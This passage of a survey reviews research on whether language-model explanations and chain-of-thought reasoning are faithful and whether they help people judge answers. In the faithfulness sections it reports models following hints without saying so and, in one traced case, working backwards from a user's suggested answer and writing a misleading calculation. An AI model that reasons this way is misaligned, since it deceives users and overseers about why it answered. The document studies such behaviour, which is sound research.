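They also ran eight existing tests on 11 open models, and the results varied widely between tests. For Llama 2 7B on one task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, the weakest model, scored 100% on the hint test and on paraphrasing, but 0% when the researchers cut its reasoning, added mistakes or replaced it with dots. GPT-2 hardly reacts to changes in its input, so it is rated faithful when a test expects the answer to stay the same and unfaithful when a test expects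 it to change.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, computes Shapley values for the words of the input twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and compares the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{a \cdot e}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert}$$

where $a$ holds the words' contributions to the answer and $e$ their contributions to the explanation. If "3" and "!" contribute 0.7 and 0.3 to the answer but 0.2 and 0.8 to the explanation, the result is 0.61. The averages on three tasks ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, so the models mostly used the input very differently when explaining. Some difference is harmless, because an explanation may have to repeat names that the answer didn't depend on. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP measures consistency too.

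Their argument is much stronger against tests that a model passes than against tests that it fails. When swapping two candidates' genders reverses a model's choice, we can tell without looking inside the network that gender affected the choice. An explanation that implies otherwise is misleading. But if the model had mentioned gender, the rest of its explanation could still be false. Tutek and colleagues' method partly answers the objection because it changes the network itself, though it still judges the result by the model's answers.

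### Does an unmentioned hint make the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava also question the failures. Any readable explanation omits most of a network's computation, so one that doesn't mention the professor may be incomplete without being false.

They ran two of the other tests on the chains that had failed the hint test. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. Erasing a step from the model's parameters changed the answer for at least half of the Llama 3.2 3B chains that they could test this way. By those standards, many of the "unfaithful" chains contained reasoning that affected the answer.

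The factorial question shows how both results can hold. A hint suggesting A might lead the model to write "3! = 3", and that sentence might then lead it to choose A. The sentence would be a cause of the answer, and removing it could change the answer back to B. But the written reasoning would not explain why the model made the error. Zaman and Srivastava tested for this pattern with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the reasoning from the part that goes straight to the answer. They found that part of the effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

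They also checked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the $n$ responses that followed the hint, of which $c$ mentioned it. The probability that at least one of $k$ responses drawn from these mentions the hint is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. With the professor's hint and 16 draws, this came close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For the metadata and the black squares, more draws made little difference.

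Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, since unfaithful reasoning wouldn't improve with more attempts. But the formula's value rises with $k$ whenever a model sometimes mentions the hint. If 13% of responses mention it, 16 draws will include at least one mention about 90% of the time. A user normally reads only one response, which would omit the hint 87% of the time.

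Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student checking the arithmetic can see that "3! = 3" is wrong, whatever led the model to write it. But if a reader wants to know whether the model is just agreeing with a professor, a chain that doesn't mention the professor won't help, even if every step in it affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint doesn't prove a chain is unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful.

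### Looking inside the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model wrote no intermediate steps, so its output doesn't show whether it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin or simply associated Dallas with Austin.

To find out, they trained a substitute network to imitate part of the model's computation using features, which are units that each tend to respond to something a person can recognize. They then traced which features contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to favour "Austin". They also found a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes.

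The substitute model might work differently from the original, so the researchers tested the result on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. If it had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", that would have been a fair, though incomplete, account of how it reached its answer.

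In another case, the tracing contradicted the written reasoning. A user asked for help with a calculation that included a cosine the model couldn't work out, and said they had got 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to choose an intermediate value that would produce it. This is much like writing "3! = 3" after a suggestion of A. The invented value did lead to the answer, but a reader would have been misled about where that value came from.

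Tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe are among the successes. Even in those cases, it captures only part of the computation. It can show whether a particular chain of reasoning was faithful, but not how often chains are faithful.

Several papers from 2026 look for simpler signals inside models. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* reports a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes (small classifiers that read a network's internal numbers) to predict whether a model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a language model that read the entire written reasoning. After the model had finished writing, they did better. The network's internal state therefore contains information about the hint that its text doesn't reveal. The early predictions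 don't prove that the answer was already fixed, because the probes may partly detect that the model is unsure and likely to follow any suggestion.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines Lanham and colleagues' approach with measurements of internal states. The method corrupts a step, cuts off everything after it, and tracks what changes inside the network to find which part of a chain has the most influence. The tasks include arithmetic and logic, but the paper uses only problems that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether the reasoning behind a wrong answer is equally informative.

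Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate a model's internal computation into words at each token of its reasoning. They train a classifier on these traces to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful, and report that the method generalizes to other data sets and types of model. Such a classifier needs training chains already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. If the labels come from a hint test, the classifier will learn to reproduce that test's labels, including any that wrongly mark a chain as unfaithful when it is only incomplete.

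## Do explanations help people judge a model's answers?

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. In user studies, explanations mostly help people recognise right answers. They help less with wrong answers, and a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can leave people worse off than no explanation. User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried to estimate usefulness by comparing a model's highlights with people's, or by giving the explanation to another model.

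### Overlap with human highlights

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, compared highlights from four reading-comprehension networks with human highlights. They used integrated gradients to score every word in a SQuAD passage, then removed words in order of score until the network's answer became wrong, and used the removed words as the highlight. For 500 questions, pairs of annotators marked the words they thought most important for reaching the answer, and were told not to mark only the answer itself.

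The table shows precision and recall measured against the words that people marked. The last two columns exclude the words of the answer.

| Network | Share of passage removed | Precision | Recall | Precision without answer | Recall without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7% | 95% | 17% | 23% | 5% |
| BiDAF | 16% | 86% | 20% | 29% | 9% |
| QANet | 17% | 83% | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| DCN | 22% | 65% | 27% | 23% | 14% |

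The paper's abstract gives precision as 40% to 80% and recall as 6% to 19%. These ranges match neither version, but recall is low whichever figures are used.

People's highlights and BERT's overlap mostly on the answer itself. When the question was what Marie Curie was the first female recipient of, people marked her name and the whole phrase about the first female recipient of the Nobel Prize, while BERT's highlight contained only "Nobel Prize". This is partly because the program stops removing words once the network can no longer select the right answer. Removing "Nobel Prize" is enough to cause that, so the program doesn't reach the words that connect the answer to the question. It also ranks words by the size of their scores, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, so a word that counted against the answer can end up in the highlight.

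Low overlap can also result from the network's bad reasoning. One question asks what colour pants the Broncos wore, and the passage mentions "white jerseys with matching white pants". DCN correctly answered "white", but its highlight centred on the jerseys. If DCN did take the colour from the jerseys, the highlight accurately reflected its bad reasoning, and a highlight that matched people's would have hidden the problem. Changing the passage to give the team orange pants would test this, because a network that relied on the jerseys would still answer "white".

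High overlap isn't proof of faithfulness either, since attention weights had the best overlap in *ERASER* but did poorly on comprehensiveness.

### Training models to use the regions that people use

Some researchers have tried to increase the overlap through training. For questions about images, they aim for visual grounding, meaning that the answer depends on the relevant part of the picture. Two methods, HINT and SCR, find the regions that most affect a network's answer and penalise the network if these differ from the regions people consider important. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, a data set whose common answers differ between training and test. For example, most bananas might be yellow in the training questions and green in the test questions, so a network that has only memorised common answers does badly.

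In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. The table shows accuracy on the VQA-CP test questions.

| Regions that the training favoured | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
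| Random regions that change during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The improvement therefore didn't come from better grounding. All these versions lowered accuracy on the training questions, from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalties made the networks forget the common answers, which helps only when the test has different common answers. On VQA v2, where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The researchers also tried a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Accuracy on VQA-CP still reached 48.9% with this penalty, which uses no information about image regions.

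Training on relevant regions improved grounding somewhat compared with training on the wrong ones. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. These figures are rough because Shrestha and colleagues measured influence with the plain gradient, which can miss an input's contribution.

*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) proposes a more direct test, which runs the model three times on each question: once with every object in the image, once with only the objects that annotators marked as relevant, and once with only the others. The model passes if its first two answers match and the third differs. If the question is "What is the woman on the left holding?", a model that answers "phone" for almost any photograph would fail, because it would still answer "phone" with the woman and the phone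 removed. The test combines the ideas behind sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so it also depends on how a model reacts to incomplete input. A failure doesn't show which objects the model used.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation. For example, a reader who saw "Peru" highlighted could predict the toy classifier's next mistake. Researchers can use simulatability to compare very different kinds of explanations, such as a highlighted word and a paragraph of reasoning.

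Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, made such a comparison with 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. A small open model answers the first question and an explanation is added, then a predictor guesses how the same model will answer the second. The predictor makes one guess without the explanation and one with it, and the benefit is the difference in accuracy:

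$$\Delta = \text{Score}_{\text{with explanation}} - \text{Score}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

The predictor was GPT-5-mini, a language model, so the results don't directly show what would help a person.

Some of the explanations were word or sentence attributions put into plain English. A program altered parts of the input to measure how much each one affected the answer, then inserted the highest-scoring part into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o-mini reworded the attributions more fluently. The rest were rationales that the models wrote before or after answering. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

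| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

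Reasoning written before the answer helped most, and single words were useless. Attributions reworded to be more fluent did much worse than the same kind of evidence in a stiff template. Adding a word to the sentence roughly halved the benefit for two of the models, even though the predictor had lost no information. The score evidently depends on both what the text contains and how this predictor processes it.

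The benefit may also have little to do with the model being explained. In one example, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed that the model would answer 1890. After reading the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the predictor correctly guessed that the model would decline to answer. That fact would help anyone answer the question, so it would help predict the answer of any competent model.

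Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the predictor predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from help with the passage, and the rest from information about Llama in particular.

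They also trained small models to imitate the original models' answers, with and without the explanations as extra training material. Only reasoning written before the answer consistently helped. The advantage of highlighting sentences may therefore be limited to this way of testing.

### Trust, accuracy and spotting errors

Studies with people measure at least three outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse. Trust is how readily people accept the model's answers, or how much confidence they report in it. Accuracy is how often people reach the right answer with the model's help, and error-spotting is how often they reject its wrong answers.

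Suppose that a model judges 100 claims to be true or false and is correct on 80 of them. Ann trusts the model and accepts every verdict, so she is right 80 times but catches none of the 20 errors. Ben accepts 60 of the correct verdicts and rejects 16 of the wrong ones. He is right only 76 times, but he catches 80% of the errors. A study that reports only accuracy would favour whatever made people behave like Ann, even though Ben is much better at spotting errors.

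Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, studied trust and accuracy with a quiz game called Quizbowl. Each question appears word by word and becomes easier as it goes on. Players can interrupt at any point to answer, and they gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one. A computer teammate offered up to three kinds of help, in random combinations:

- its ten best guesses, with scores
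- the training text behind its top guess
- highlights on the words of the question that matched that text

The researchers used a simple search-based model whose scores come directly from matching words, so they could study the usefulness of explanations without worrying much about their faithfulness.

The study analysed 1,983 answers from 30 quiz enthusiasts and 600 from 30 novices hired online. Highlights improved the enthusiasts' accuracy most, while the training text improved the novices' accuracy most. Showing both helped the enthusiasts further but not the novices, who may have had too much to read. These rankings come from a regression that also estimates each player's skill and the difficulty of each of 160 questions. For the novices, it estimates about 200 quantities from 600 answers, so the ranking of explanations for that group is uncertain.

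The effect on trust was clearer. Without help, novices interrupted much later than enthusiasts. With help, they interrupted at about the same point but were still less accurate. Novices got more questions right early on, but also accepted bad guesses that enthusiasts ignored. Knowing the subject evidently helped people decide when to use an explanation.

Expertise didn't always prevent mistakes. In a question about Copernicus, three enthusiasts rejected the computer's correct guess and answered incorrectly. The training text supported the guess, but it included the statement that a preface "was not actually by him", and the "not" may have misled them. But in a question about Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*, three enthusiasts who saw the training text answered correctly before the halfway point, while nobody without the text answered correctly until 72% of the question had appeared.

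### Deciding whether to accept an answer

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, tested more directly whether people could spot a system's errors. They hired 75 online workers for each of seven conditions. Each worker saw or heard the system's answers to 40 real Google queries and accepted or rejected each answer. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong, which means accepting every answer would give 50% accuracy.

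| What the worker received | Correct decisions | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer | 57.2% | |
| Spoken answer and the system's confidence | 68.1% | 40% |
| The same, with one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 34% |
| The same, with a one-sentence summary by a person | 71.3% | |
| The same, with a whole passage | 70.4% | |
| Answer, confidence and one sentence on screen | 74.7% | 32% |
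| Answer, confidence and a whole passage on screen | 77.6% | 30% |

Confidence alone is a strong baseline that many studies of explanations omit, but the spoken sentence still improved on it. Since half of the answers were right, the figures imply that the sentence raised acceptance of right answers from about 76% to 85% and lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 34%. The spoken summary and the spoken passage helped people accept right answers but didn't significantly help them reject wrong ones.

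The best format depended on whether people were reading or listening. A passage was significantly more useful on screen than in speech, where 78% of the comments asked for shorter responses. On screen, the passage's small lead over the sentence could be due to chance. No condition showed only the answer and confidence on screen, so some of the advantage of the last two conditions may come from reading instead of listening.

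In 60% to 65% of the workers' errors, the evidence sounded relevant but didn't answer the question. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, for example, the system answered "Saint Anthony of Padua" and gave a sentence about his birth and religious order. Many people accepted the answer, although the sentence doesn't mention adoption. Another 30% to 35% of the errors involved words shared by the question and the evidence. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered "30" and cited as evidence that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, "with 15 teams in each league". People accepted this answer even though the evidence contains the correct one, 15.

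Workers' own ratings did not reflect most of these differences. At least 80% said the responses helped them, whether they received the model's confidence alone or any of the explanations, compared with half of those who received only the answer.

González and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on sentiment and law-school admission questions, where explanations were no more useful than the model's confidence and made people accept more wrong predictions. They suggest that a highlight in a review only points to text the reader already has, while a passage from Wikipedia adds information the reader can use to check the answer. This could also explain why a retrieved passage can help people even if they learn nothing about how the model used it.

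The explanations probably looked somewhat better in this study than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers removed cases where the answer was right but the explanation failed to justify it before they chose the questions. Users would sometimes see such cases and reject a right answer.

### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

Schuff and colleagues measured how often deleting selected sentences changes a HotpotQA model's answer. They also tested whether such measurements predict what helps people. They showed 40 participants the answers and selected sentences for 25 questions and asked whether each answer was correct. Each participant saw the output of one of three systems or the human annotations. The first was the improved HotpotQA model, the second hid the unselected sentences before answering, and the third used a training penalty designed to tie the answer to the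 selected sentences.

They proposed two scores that don't need human annotations:

$$\text{FARM}(k) = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(k)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(k)}, \qquad \text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A + O}$$

Here $c_{\text{rel}}(k)$ is the share of answers that change after deleting up to $k$ selected sentences, and $c_{\text{irr}}(k)$ is the share that change after deleting up to $k$ unselected ones. $A$ is the number of answers, $I$ is the number found inside the selected sentences and $O$ the number found outside them. The first system's figures, 77% and 16%, give a FARM score of 0.77 / 1.16 = 0.66. The last two columns compare people's judgments with those for the first system.

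| System | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA | Correct judgments | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved HotpotQA model | 52.5 | 66.2 | 60.5 | | |
| Hides unselected sentences | 50.7 | 75.5 | 70.6 | 9.2% more | 9.3% fewer |
| Training penalty | 49.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 | 10.8% more | 6.4% fewer |

The system with the highest joint F1 was the least useful to people. One reason is that F1 doesn't reward evidence that makes a wrong answer easy to recognise. Suppose a model gives the wrong birthplace and selects the sentence it misread as evidence. A reader could spot the mistake immediately, but the selection might score zero because annotators marked only the evidence for the right answer.

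The evidence for FARM and LocA is weaker. Both ranked the three systems correctly by how often people accepted wrong answers, but three systems have only six possible orders. Schuff and colleagues compared many automatic scores with ten measures of people's judgments, so some perfect matches would occur by chance. Neither score ranked the systems correctly by the share of correct judgments. The systems also differed in how often they answered correctly, which affects how many mistakes people had a chance to make.

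Schuff later included a case study of systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (Schuff, 2024). The study compared automatic scores with several kinds of user ratings and found the connection "weak and conflated". An automatic score may help discard bad systems, but it can't replace a user study.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

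Retrieved evidence exists independently of the model's answer, unlike an explanation the model writes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of help on 80 online workers, 16 in each of five conditions. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a game in which people write statements designed to fool others. The task is fact-checking, but it resembles judging a yes/no answer.

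The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which read ten Wikipedia paragraphs and gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right in three of the conditions.

| What people saw | All claims | Claims GPT-3.5 got right | Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| The ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
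| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People were as accurate overall with the explanations as with the paragraphs, and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen only the claim, and worse than if they had guessed. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many commented that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

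Which kind of help gives higher accuracy therefore depends on how often the model is right. If it is right for a share $p$ of the claims and people keep responding as they did in the study, explanations do better than paragraphs when

$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.70. With a model that is right 95% of the time, readers of explanations would reach about 84% accuracy and readers of paragraphs about 78%. The first group would still catch only 35% of the model's errors. A better model could therefore make explanations look more successful without making people any better at noticing when it is wrong. The calculation is only illustrative, because people might trust a better model more, and the 35% varied widely between participants.

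The study also can't show how much harm came from the explanation and how much from the verdict, because no group saw the verdict alone. People who followed every GPT-3.5 verdict would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than people who saw the explanations (74%). The audit of question-classifier explanations also lacked a verdict-only group.

Si and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, GPT-3.5 generated arguments for and against each claim. For the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, the argument against it was that Neptune has 14, which supposedly contradicted the claim. Seeing both sides can expose such errors. In the other, people saw an explanation with citations and the paragraphs it cited. Both remedies made people rely less on wrong explanations, but neither made them more accurate than seeing the paragraphs alone.

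Other studies of fact-checking also found that people's judgments can suffer. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* found that online workers who saw a language model's labels and explanations tended to overestimate how truthful statements were, and that wrong labels misled them. The workers reported less confidence when they made mistakes by relying on the model, so they may have sensed that something was wrong, but not strongly enough to reject the label.

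*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized experiment on political headlines. The language model identified false headlines well, but its fact checks did not consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones (Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*). In some cases people believed true headlines less and dubious ones more.
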